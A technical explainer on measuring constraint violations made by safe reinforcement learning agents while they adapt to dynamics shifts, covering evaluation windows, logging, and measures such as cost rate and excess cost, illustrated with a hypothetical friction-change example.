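# Accounting for Violations During the Adaptation Period in Safe Reinforcement Learning Evaluation

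## Why final cost can hide violations made while an agent adapts

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The software, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and learning usually means adjusting the network's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The agent interacts with its surroundings in episodes, each of which starts from a fresh position and often runs for a set number of steps. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return.

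Some of the trials will be harmful, and safe reinforcement learning tries to limit them. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against doing this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent collides with something. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. They proposed instead that the environment return a separate cost alongside the reward at each step. In Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks they released with the paper, the cost is by default 1 when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a budget, d, which is the highest cost per episode they will allow.

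The standard model for this arrangement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and the budget. For episodes of T steps, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

> maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

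where r and c are the reward and cost at each step and E is the average over all the episodes that π might produce. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, so an acceptable policy does something unsafe on at most one step in forty, on average. Theoretical versions often give later costs less weight than earlier ones. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a recent benchmark with the same budget of 25, define the constraint that way and then report the plain sum.

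Because the constraint applies to an average, a single episode can exceed the budget without violating the constraint. The constraint also applies to a single policy, but an agent that is still learning may follow a different policy in every episode. The formula does not specify which of these policies must meet the budget, so the evaluator has to decide.

### How agents adapt to a dynamics shift

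A dynamics shift is a change in how the environment responds to actions. For example, if the floor becomes slippery, a braking command that used to stop a robot in time may let it slide into a hazard. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give the example of a Mars rover that meets unfamiliar terrain while its parts wear out. In one of their experiments, they remove a leg from a simulated two-legged runner, so commands to the missing joints have no effect. A policy that suited the old dynamics may be less safe until the agent adjusts to the new ones. The adaptation period is the stretch of experience from the shift to a stated end point, and an adaptation run is one complete pass through that period by one independently trained agent.

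Agents commonly adjust in one of three ways, or in a mixture of them.

The most direct way for an agent to adapt is to keep updating its parameters. The agent acts with its current policy, records what happened, works out which changes to the network would raise reward or lower cost, makes them and repeats. Coursey and colleagues' agents learn this way for a million steps in each condition. This is a drawback for safety because the agent learns about danger from the costs it incurs. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that neither store past experience nor build a model of the environment must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

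Other agents keep their parameters fixed after training and infer the new conditions from recent history. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) first trains a set of networks whose weighted sum can approximate many different dynamics. At deployment, the agent fits the weights to recent transitions (state, action, next state) by least squares, and the policy receives them as an extra input. If friction changes, for example, the weights change too, and the policy adjusts without retraining.

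In-context reinforcement learning goes further and gives the network the history itself. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set out the safety version of the problem, in which the agent must adapt to unfamiliar tasks while keeping its cost below a budget that the user chooses. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to read the states, actions, rewards and costs of earlier episodes. The network's parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour changes as this record grows. The proposed method also penalises actions with high predicted cost, raising the penalty after an episode that goes over the budget and lowering it after one that stays under. The record is empty at the start of an adaptation run. In two of the paper's navigation tests, the agent cannot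 sense a hazard until it touches one, so it may first learn where the hazards are by incurring cost.

The third approach adds a shield, which replaces actions it predicts to be unsafe before the agent carries them out. In the adaptive shielding study, the policy proposes several candidate actions, and a model predicts the state each would lead to. The shield discards candidates that fall short of a safety margin based on the model's past prediction errors. This shield uses the same fitted weights as the policy, so it also needs some transitions from the new conditions before its predictions fit them. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a shield with an in-context agent.

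Any of these agents can therefore exceed the budget early and stay within it later. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common training methods built on the CMDP generally do not guarantee that the agent meets its constraints throughout learning.

### Why evaluations usually report final cost

Final cost is an agent's average cost per episode after it has adapted or, in ordinary training, finished learning. Current papers rely on it heavily. Tomilin and colleagues train each method for 500 million steps, run the finished policy for 128 episodes and call it safe if its average cost is below 25. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows what it describes as the standard protocol of a widely used benchmark and judges a policy by its average cost over 20 evaluation episodes in each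 of three training runs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves versions of each policy during training, picks one per training run using short tests, and evaluates it on 1,000 episodes.

The convention of judging an agent by its final cost developed in simulation, where it makes sense. Most of the field's successes came from simulators, and Ray and colleagues say that dangerous exploration there is "usually not concerning". Simulated collisions hurt nobody, and only the finished policy will control a real machine, so only its cost can correspond to harm. The case for the convention is even stronger for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data and take no actions while they learn.

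Final cost is also easier to estimate precisely. Once a policy has stopped changing, an evaluator can run it as often as they like. The third episode after a shift, however, happens only once in each adaptation run, so the evaluator would have to repeat the whole adaptation many times to estimate its expected cost equally well.

The main argument fails once the agent adapts on a real machine. Every episode of the adaptation period then happens in the physical world, where an early collision does as much damage as a late one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, states that a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly is not acceptable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes the same point about temporary unsafe actions that cause accidents and damage equipment. Coursey and colleagues call transient violations during adaptation unacceptable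 in physical systems, although their own experiments treat safety as a soft constraint that need only hold on average.

The designer also can't count on undoing a bad adaptation. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, that going back to an earlier policy does not repair a mechanical fault or restore the old friction. They recommend that a safety check on an adapted policy cover its costs under both old and current conditions, including costs from the adaptation trials.

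The CMDP formula leaves open which of an agent's successive policies must meet the constraint, and some researchers require all of them to, including the first. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) require the expected cost to stay within the budget d in each of the N learning episodes, but tolerate poor task performance along the way. They tested their method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a cautious policy from a simulator and continued learning on the physical track, while the researchers recorded reward and cost after each iteration. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the budget throughout, which the researchers could not have established by measuring only the last policy. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues likewise impose the budget on each episode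 of an in-context adaptation.

Published results show that final cost can hide earlier violations. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run forward without breaking a speed limit. All four met the cost budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, which the paper notes that tables of final performance cannot show. The agents were learning from scratch in a simulator, so the violations harmed nothing and involved no dynamics shift, but final cost would omit violations during a real adaptation in the same way. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more directly relevant because its agents face changing conditions. Its proposed method had lower violation rates than the alternatives early in adaptation, but the difference shrank later, so an evaluation of only the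 later period would have shown less of the method's advantage.

From the start, Ray and colleagues recommended reporting more than final cost. Under their protocol, researchers report the final policy's return and cost, along with a measure of the total cost the agent incurred throughout training to learn that policy.

### Three methods after a friction change

In a hypothetical example, the friction of a robot's floor changes, and three methods, A, B and C, each adapt to it over ten episodes of 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step adds 1 to an episode's cost, so a cost of 90 means that 90 of the 1,000 steps were unsafe. The cost budget is 25. The final cost is the average cost of the last five episodes.

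| Episode | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 | 70 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 7 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 9 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| **Final cost (episodes 6–10)** | **8** | **24** | **12** |

Nine of the thirty episodes in the table went over the budget, all in the half of the run that the final cost leaves out. By final cost, all three methods pass, and A looks safest, with C second and B a distant third, barely inside the budget. But A was over the budget for its first three episodes, starting at more than three times the budget. B was over for five episodes, though never by more than 3. C stayed at 12 except for one episode at 70, which came after three episodes at 12.

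It is hard to call A the safest method from these figures without knowing how much harm an unsafe step does. If each one is a scrape against a padded barrier, A's early violations may be acceptable given its low cost afterwards. If some are collisions that could break the robot or injure a bystander, A took most of its risk in the first three episodes, and a real robot might not have survived to reach the later episodes with a cost of 8. An evaluator can include the early episodes by comparing total cost, the total amount above the budget, or the highest cost in a single episode, but these measures may favor different methods.

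Final cost still provides information that a record of the early episodes lacks. If the new friction lasts for thousands of episodes, A will take 16 fewer unsafe steps per episode than B, which will eventually outweigh its bad start, provided the harm from each step is small and repairable. But if the robot moves to a different floor every ten episodes and has to adapt each time, final cost leaves out half of its episodes. Coursey and colleagues' damaged runner also has to adapt repeatedly, because it loses or regains a leg seven times in a single training sequence. The weight given to final cost should therefore depend partly on how long the agent will operate before the next shift. The evaluator has to find this out from the deployment, because the cost table does not include it.

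## Deciding which violations count and recording them

In the friction example, the shift came just before episode 1, the table ended at episode 10, and nothing interrupted the robot in between. A real adaptation may have no obvious first or last episode, and a person may intervene partway through. The evaluator therefore has to define an evaluation window, the stretch of experience whose violations count, and decide how to treat anything unusual inside it. They should make both decisions before the experiment, because someone who has seen the results can easily choose a window that makes a favoured method look better.

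### Where the window starts

In a simulator, the evaluator usually causes the shift and can start the window at that exact step. For example, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid containing a diamond of costly cells, then replaced the diamond with a square and let the agent adjust. This shift changed only the costs, not the dynamics, but the start of the window can be set the same way.

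Outside a simulator, nobody may notice that a floor is wet until the robot slides on it. The log contains the moment when the agent or a monitor detects the shift, but may not contain the moment when the shift happened. Starting the window at detection leaves out the violations that revealed the shift. If method A from the friction example needed two episodes over the budget before its detector fired, the window would open at episode 3 and leave out 150 unsafe steps. A slower detector would leave out more and make its method look safer. When the true time is unknown, it is better to log continuously and give every method the same start, such as the last routine check the robot passed, even if this includes a few episodes from before the shift.

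When an agent trains in a simulator and then moves to a physical machine, the natural point to start counting violations is its first real-world step. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses this starting point. Its agent may violate constraints while training on simulated tasks, but every policy it runs on the real test task, including the first, must satisfy the constraint.

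"First real-world step" can still be ambiguous. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their method on the same kind of remote-controlled race car as Wendl and colleagues. Before online learning began, they collected 25,000 real transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving if each transition is one control step. Their plot marks the end of this warm-up. A window that opens at the mark counts only the violations during online learning, while one that opens with the warm-up counts all the violations involved in getting the whole system to work. Both are reasonable, but a comparison has to use the same one for every method.

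Some evaluators deliberately leave out the start of learning. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) says this can be reasonable if the application has an initial phase with no cost, such as when an engineer supervises a factory robot during early learning. An evaluator who leaves out early violations for this reason needs evidence that the application has such a phase. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) excludes the first 30% of training when measuring how often violations occur, which would be a poor default for an adaptation study because the worst violations often come first.

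### Where the window ends

A fixed horizon gives every method the same amount of experience. Vignola and colleagues ran the car for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions, regardless of its performance. The alternative is a settling rule, which ends the adaptation period once the agent seems to have adapted, for instance after five consecutive episodes within the budget. This rule has some appeal because it fits the ordinary meaning of "adaptation" and matches a deployment in which a supervisor watches the robot until it behaves acceptably and then leaves.

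The trouble is that each method then gets a window of its own length. This is what happens to the three methods in the friction example:

| Method | Window under the five-episode rule | Average cost in that window | Average cost over all ten episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 episodes | 29.9 | 25.5 |
| B | 10 episodes | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| C | 9 episodes | 18.4 | 17.8 |

Method A settles first, so its window excludes two of its lowest-cost episodes. A looks clearly worse than B under the settling rule and marginally better over the common horizon, although each agent's behavior is the same under both measurements. The number of clean episodes the rule requires also matters. If it required only three, C's window would close after episode 3, just before the episode with a cost of 70.

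An agent can also meet the rule by luck. If each episode independently has an even chance of going over the budget, the agent has about a 70% chance of producing five clean episodes in a row within 75 episodes, and the rule would then declare it adapted. Another agent may never settle, in which case its window has no end.

A common horizon avoids these problems, and the evaluator can still report separately when each agent settled. The horizon should be long enough that it doesn't end while the agent is still getting worse, but not so long that thousands of episodes with few violations obscure the early ones. The best guide to its length is how long the agent will operate before the next shift. An agent that faces several shifts, like the simulated runner that repeatedly loses and regains a leg, needs a separate horizon for each.

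Evaluators should measure the horizon in environment steps, at least if episodes can end early. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps give a robot five times as many steps in which to violate a constraint as ten that end after 200. Learning updates are an even worse unit. In the last phase of their adaptation test, Girstl and colleagues retrain the full network for 100,000 gradient steps, which are adjustments to the network's parameters. An agent can make many such adjustments from one recorded transition or only a few from thousands, so the number of gradient steps doesn't determine how long the agent was at risk.

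### Actual experience and test episodes

A learning agent often explores, which means trying actions other than the ones it currently estimates to be best. Commonly this is done by adding some randomness to the policy's choices. The evaluator can record the violations that occur during learning, including those that happen during exploration. Or they can periodically pause learning, freeze the policy, and run it in separate test episodes, usually with the randomness switched off. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning papers use separate test episodes.

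An agent's violation count can depend heavily on whether it is tested with its random actions switched on. *Assured RL* (2020) compares two agents learning to cross a small grid, where bumping into a wall is a violation. A standard agent picks a random action on about one step in ten. Even after it has learned that an action is as bad as possible, it sometimes takes that action by chance, so its violation count keeps climbing. The other agent deletes actions from its options once it finds them unsafe, and its count levels off. Both learn to reach the goal about equally fast. If an evaluator tested the standard agent with its randomness switched off, it would avoid the walls it already knew about, and most of the difference between the two agents would disappear.

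Vandergrift and colleagues ran two standard algorithms and plotted returns from both test episodes and the agents' actual experience. The test returns were smoother and higher. The gap was modest, but they expect a much larger one where a single exploratory action can derail the agent. They describe an agent that controls chemical dosing at a water treatment plant while it learns. The doses it actually gives affect the plant, and the policy without exploration never runs.

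An agent can do worse in test episodes than it did in training. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a training run on a simulated four-legged robot that logged a return of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through. The final policy scored −628 when tested without randomness. This is one run, and the figures measure reward, not cost. The policy also kept changing between the two measurements, so switching off exploration may explain only part of the drop. Still, the example shows that test scores and training logs are poor substitutes for each other.

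A careful researcher might still use test episodes, as Vignola and colleagues did. Their method is meant to keep the policy's expected cost within the budget at every learning episode. The cost of one episode is a noisy estimate of the expected cost, because it varies between attempts with the same policy. In a simulated comparison of three versions of the method, they therefore estimated the cost at each learning episode from five evaluation trajectories. They reported the worst result over all learning episodes, both for the average of the five trajectories and for the highest of them. Two versions had no violations on either task. The third had very small ones when balancing a pole on a cart.

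This is a sensible way to check a claim about expected cost, and testing at every learning episode is much better than testing occasionally. An evaluator who tested method C only after episodes 5 and 10 would probably miss a problem in episode 4. But the five trajectories do not measure the harm that occurred during learning. They are extra attempts by the same agent, and the episode it learned from may have gone better or worse than all of them. The difference may be small here because the method explores by requiring the policy itself to visit uncertain situations rather than by adding random noise. The agent would then explore in the test trajectories too, provided the evaluator keeps that requirement switched on.

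On a real machine such as a car, five test drives for every learning episode would also mean six times as much driving, and a collision during a test drive damages the car just as one during learning does. Vandergrift and colleagues say that such test runs should count as part of the agent's interaction with the world.

The main figure for violations during adaptation should therefore come from the agent's actual experience, as Safety Gym's creators also asked. Test episodes instead measure how safe the current policy would be if learning stopped at that point. Several researchers already report both. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) treats the cost incurred during data collection and the safety of the tested policy as separate results. Tomilin and colleagues supplement their tests of the finished policy with violations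 computed from the training curves.

The label "test episode" needs some detail to be useful. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that researchers often leave exploration on when evaluating game-playing agents. Freezing an in-context agent's parameters does not stop it from adapting, so the evaluator has to save the agent's record of earlier episodes before a test and restore it afterward. Otherwise the agent gets extra practice from the test.

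### Simulation, pretraining and tuning

Whether an evaluator should count violations in a simulator depends on what the simulator is for. If an agent trains there before adapting on a real robot, as in Ni and Kamgarpour's set-up, the simulator violations belong outside the adaptation window. If the whole experiment takes place in simulation and the simulated robot stands in for a real one, all violations after the shift count, because they are what the experiment measures. Wendl and colleagues let their policy try potentially unsafe behaviour inside a learned model. Violations there should not count, since no robot moves.

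A simulator that stands in for the real world should also share the real world's limits. Vandergrift and colleagues object to running many copies of the environment at once, which no physical robot can do. One popular algorithm uses up to 1,024 copies. With that many, it would go through 1,024 first episodes at once after a shift, and an evaluator who recorded only the average would understate the total violations by a factor of about a thousand.

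Tuning raises a similar problem. Researchers usually try many settings of an algorithm and keep only the best run, so the violations in the other runs go uncounted. In deployment, violations caused by a bad setting would count. If someone picks the best of twenty settings by running each of them on the friction change, the published adaptation run is about the twentieth encounter with that shift. Tuning on other shifts avoids most of this problem. Failing that, the evaluator should at least report how many runs they discarded.

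It is harder to decide whether to count violations from pretraining on real data. The 25,000 pretraining transitions for Vignola and colleagues' car came from physical driving, so any collisions among them were real. Leaving them out does not undermine the paper's main hardware comparison, because both versions of the method started from the same data. It would matter if one method needed seven minutes of driving in advance and the other needed none. The evaluator should then report violations from pretraining and from the adaptation window separately, because one set of pretraining data may serve for many later shifts.

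### Resets, early termination and interventions

Each episode begins with a reset, which takes no effort in a simulator. On hardware, someone has to carry the car back to the start. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their episodic set-up effectively requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice. A reset also affects safety because it takes the robot out of any trouble it was in. A robot wedged against a barrier could keep adding violations for hours, but the count stops when the episode ends. Damage done while returning the robot to the start should also count, and the evaluator should report who performed the resets and how many there were.

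Early termination can lower the recorded cost much more. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes ending an episode as soon as the agent violates its constraint. There is a good argument for doing this in training. An ideal policy never breaks the constraint, so the agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation, and cutting off bad episodes speeds up learning. But the recorded cost then leaves out any violations that would have come later in the episode. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes methods that stop an episode when its cost passes the limit. According to a footnote, this is why some of their reported costs are exactly 25.00.

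Suppose an agent does something unsafe on every tenth step, adding 1 to its cost each time. In a full episode of 1,000 steps, its cost is 100, four times the budget of 25. If each episode instead stops when the cost reaches 25, it lasts 250 steps and just meets the budget. After 1,000 steps, the agent has still accumulated a cost of 100, but over four episodes. An evaluator who runs ten episodes of each version will record a total cost of 1,000 for the full episodes and 250 for those that stop early, even though the agent behaves identically in both.

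The lower cost is real if the deployed robot will have the same automatic stop and someone will take it out of service after a stop. If the robot will instead start again, the evaluator should compare costs over an equal number of steps. Accidents can also end episodes early. A legged robot that falls at step 40 may have no recorded cost if the cost function covers only hazard zones, so the evaluator has to log why each episode ended.

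Shields and human supervisors prevent harm that the agent would have caused. The simplest way to account for this is to count interventions in a separate column from cost. Adding a blocked action to the cost would mean counting a collision that didn't happen. The interventions still need to be recorded, because an agent that stays within its budget because a person stopped it thirty times has not adapted very well and may be dangerous without supervision. All cost that does occur still goes in the cost column, whoever was in control at the time, because the damage is the same.

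In Wendl and colleagues' method, the agent adds up its cost during an episode and switches to its cautious prior policy when necessary to stay safe. The prior policy might control the last ten steps or the last nine hundred, which would imply very different things about how much the agent has learned. A single flag per episode would record both cases the same way, so it is better to count the steps on which something other than the learned policy chose the action.

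### What to log

One row per episode is enough. These three invented rows show an agent after a friction change:

| Run | Shift | Episode | Steps | Cost | Reward | Interventions | Termination |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 07 | friction | 1 | 1,000 | 19 | 12.6 | 0 | time limit |
| 07 | friction | 2 | 250 | 25 | 3.1 | 0 | cost limit |
| 07 | friction | 3 | 640 | 9 | 7.8 | 45 | human stop |

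A separate file should list the method, random seed, budget and pretraining cost for each adaptation run. Test episodes belong in another file so that nobody accidentally adds them to the agent's actual experience.

The following pseudocode produces the log for a window of H steps:

```
for each run:
    load the pretrained agent and apply the shift
    used = 0; episode = 0
    while used < H:
        episode += 1
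        steps = cost = reward = interventions = 0
        ending = none
        reset the environment
        while ending is none:
            proposed = action from the learned policy, exploration on
            executed = action after any shield, backup policy or human
            r, c, ending = carry out executed in the environment
            steps += 1; used += 1
            reward += r; cost += c
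            if executed differs from proposed: interventions += 1
            if used == H and ending is none: ending = "window end"
            let the agent learn
        write run, shift, episode, steps, cost, reward,
              interventions, ending
```

If the window closes in the middle of an episode, the label "window end" marks the last row as incomplete, so that an evaluator does not mistake its low cost for an improvement. On hardware, the code should also write to disk during the episode, because a crash that destroys the robot may otherwise erase the record of what happened.

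The total cost is the sum of the cost column, and dividing it by the sum of the steps column gives the cost rate. The worst episode, the amount above the budget and the time to recover can also be calculated from these rows. If the software saves only averages, these measures can't all be calculated. Tetteh and Fleming wanted to plot the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes for 29 archived training runs, but the OmniSafe logs for one group of methods did not contain the cost of each episode, so they had to show the mean instead. In the friction example, averaging C's first five episodes gives 23.6, which is within the budget, and the record no longer shows that one episode had a cost of 70.

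## Adding up cost over the adaptation period

The log of the friction example contains ten episode costs for each of the three methods. To compare the methods, an evaluator usually reduces these to one or two numbers per adaptation run. The obvious way is to add them up, but the evaluator has to choose whether to count every unsafe step, only the unsafe steps beyond the budget, or only the episodes that went over budget.

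In the formulas below, K is the number of episodes in a run, Tₖ is the number of steps in episode k, Cₖ is the cost of that episode, d is the budget, and V is the number of episodes with a cost above d. Σ means a sum over all K episodes.

| Measure | Formula | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | Σ Cₖ | 255 | 256 | 178 |
| Cost rate | Σ Cₖ / Σ Tₖ | 0.0255 | 0.0256 | 0.0178 |
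| Excess cost | Σ max(Cₖ − d, 0) | 110 | 11 | 45 |
| Episodes over budget | V | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Violation frequency | V / K | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean violation size | excess cost / V | 36.7 | 2.2 | 45 |

Method A, which looked safest by final cost, doesn't come first on any of these measures. C has the lowest total cost and the fewest episodes over budget, while B has by far the lowest excess cost.

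Total cost counts every unsafe step equally, whenever it happens. A and B therefore have nearly equal totals, 255 and 256, even though A took 185 of its unsafe steps in the first three episodes and B spread its unsafe steps fairly evenly over all ten. Cost rate gives the same ranking here because every method ran for 10,000 steps.

Excess cost counts only the part of an episode's cost above the budget, so an agent can score well by staying close to the budget, even if it never gets far below it. B does well because none of its episodes went more than 3 over budget. Of its 256 unsafe steps, 245 fell within the budget and don't count.

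Violation frequency doesn't measure how large each violation is, so an episode where B incurs a cost of 28 counts the same as A's first episode, which has a cost of 90.

Mean violation size is a poor measure on its own, because an agent can improve it by behaving worse. If C's second episode had cost 27 instead of 12, C would have gone over the budget twice, but its mean violation size would have dropped from 45 to 23.5. The measure is more useful alongside violation frequency. The excess cost is the product of the two measures and K, so together they show whether the excess came from many small violations or a few large ones.

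Evaluators should check what a published figure was divided by. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports violation frequency, violation size and average episode cost during training, with a budget of 25. It defines violation size as an average over the episodes that went over the budget. Under that definition, the average cost can't be higher than the budget plus the frequency times the size, because the other episodes cost at most 25 each. For one of the older methods tested, on a task with a simulated race car, the reported frequency is 75.26% and the size is 19.93, so the average cost should be at most 40.0, but the paper reports 42.57. The figures would be consistent if the size was averaged over all episodes, with safe ones counted as zero. In the friction example, averaging that way would reduce C's mean violation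 size from 45 to 4.5 and move C from worst of the three to second best.

The number of violations also depends on the unit being counted. Belouadah and colleagues count training epochs instead of episodes, and an epoch is safe if its average episode cost is within the budget. With epochs of five episodes, A and B would each exceed the budget in one of two epochs. C would have no violations, because the average cost in both of its epochs is below the budget.

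### Why Safety Gym uses cost rate

When Ray and colleagues designed the Safety Gym protocol, researchers had no agreed way to compare violations during learning. Some looked at plots of cost and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often an agent entered an undesirable state. Ray and colleagues preferred counting and chose cost rate over total cost and excess cost, a choice they called "nonobvious and potentially controversial".

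Their main argument is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. They say equal costs usually carry equal risk, so a measure should include the cost that falls within the budget. In the friction example, B took 78 more unsafe steps than C, but its excess cost is 34 lower. If each unsafe step is a collision with a person, it would be odd to call B safer just because most of its collisions fell within the budget.

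Cost rate is also easier to interpret than total cost. A total of 255 is hard to judge without knowing the length of the run, but a rate of 0.0255 means that about one step in forty was unsafe. Multiplying the rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode, which the evaluator can compare with the budget. The averages for the three methods are 25.5, 25.6 and 17.8, so only C's was within the budget of 25.

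Cost rate also does not depend on where episodes begin and end, an advantage that Ray and colleagues don't mention. The agent that does something unsafe on every tenth step has a cost rate of 0.1 with or without early termination. Over ten episodes, its excess cost is 750 with full episodes and zero with early stops. Someone who relied on excess cost could therefore hide this agent's violations by shortening its episodes.

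The paper favours cost rate partly because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but it acknowledges two weaknesses. One is that a much longer run could "average away" early bad behaviour. In an adaptation study, the run doesn't have to be much longer for this to happen. Suppose A runs for twenty episodes instead of ten, and its cost stays at 8 per episode. Its cost rate drops from 0.0255 to 0.0168, and A now looks safer than C does over ten episodes. If C also runs for twenty episodes, with its cost staying at 12 per episode, its rate is 0.0149, which is still lower than A's. Costs usually fall as an agent adapts, so almost any method can lower its cost rate by running for longer.

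The other weakness of cost rate is that it doesn't reflect oscillation. An agent whose cost swings between 0 and 50 from one episode to the next has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. Ray and colleagues say the unstable agent is clearly less desirable, but believe cost rate is a good measure on balance.

That seems a fair judgment for ordinary training runs of equal length. Adaptation is a harder case because the evaluator most wants to see the early episodes, and a long run dilutes them.

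### The case for excess cost

The same paper also provides the best argument for leaving out cost within the budget. Ray and colleagues write that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the budget corresponds to this point. This is in tension with their argument for counting all cost. If cost within the budget does no harm, then settling at 12 gives C no safety advantage over B, which settles at 24, and excess cost is the better measure.

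Whether cost below the budget is harmless depends on where the budget came from. Suppose that cost measures how much a motor heats up, and the motor can absorb 25 units per episode and cool down before the next. Then a cost of 12 per episode is no better than a cost of 24. But a designer may also allow 25 unsafe steps per episode because no known method can do the task with fewer. In that case, the 25th unsafe step does as much damage as the 26th, and total cost is the right thing to count. Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that a person selects, and many later papers have kept their value of 25, so the budget in those papers is weak evidence about where harm begins.

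Excess cost is also sensitive to the choice of budget. If an evaluator scores the same three logs against a budget of 20, the excess costs become 125, 56 and 50, and B falls behind C. This comparison is a little unfair to B, whose costs might have been lower if its designer had set a lower target. But it shows that much of B's lead came from costs that stayed close to the original budget. An evaluator who isn't sure of the budget should try a few values.

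The strongest practical reason for using excess cost is that it can detect oscillation. Joshua Achiam, one of the authors of Safety Gym, was soon using it for this purpose. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out to fix a problem with Lagrangian methods, a popular family of safe learning algorithms. These methods subtract cost from reward using an adjustable weight, which they update after each round of learning:

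> new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (average episode cost − d))

The weight keeps growing while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost is back under budget, the weight is large and the agent is overcautious. The weight then shrinks until the agent becomes careless and the cost exceeds the budget again. Stooke and colleagues added one term that responds to the size of the current violation and another that responds to rising cost, so the agent can react before violations accumulate.

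They measured the improvement by taking the average episode cost in each round of learning, subtracting the budget, setting negative results to zero and adding up the rest. They estimated this excess cost from the data the agent was learning from, so it reflects actual experience. Responding to the current violation reduced excess cost on all four tasks, over a wide range of settings. Cost rate could have missed some of this reduction. Over ten episodes, the agent that swings between 0 and 50 has an excess cost of 125, while the one that stays at 25 has none. But excess cost detects only swings that cross the budget, so it can't distinguish an agent that alternates between 0 and 24 from one that stays at 12.

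A sum of this kind grows with the length of the run and with the number of learning rounds, which makes it hard to compare across studies. Tomilin and colleagues address this in CRAX by averaging the excess over the run and dividing by the budget:

> cumulative violation = 1 / (d × (t₁ − t₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the episode cost after t environment steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, t₀, to the end, t₁. Tomilin and colleagues obtain C(t) by evaluating the policy at intervals. In an adaptation study, the evaluator should use the logged costs instead. For K episodes of equal length, the formula then simplifies to excess cost / (d × K).

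The friction example has a budget of 25 and ten episodes, so the evaluator divides each excess cost by 250. This gives 0.44 for A, 0.044 for B and 0.18 for C. A's excess cost therefore averaged 44% of the budget per episode. The division doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the numbers easier to understand and allows comparisons between tasks with different budgets.

Dividing excess cost by the budget measures compliance rather than harm. A value of 0.44 means an average excess of 11 unsafe steps per episode if the budget is 25, and 110 if the budget is 250. The ratio is also undefined when the budget is zero, as it may be if any collision is unacceptable. The evaluator can then report total cost, which in that case equals excess cost.

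Averaging over the run also brings back the dilution problem. In a CRAX training run of 500 million steps, an agent that incurs twice the budgeted cost for the first five million steps and stays within budget afterwards would have a cumulative violation of 0.01. That value may be reasonable for training in a simulator. But on a real robot, five million steps is 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and every one of those episodes would have twice the permitted cost.

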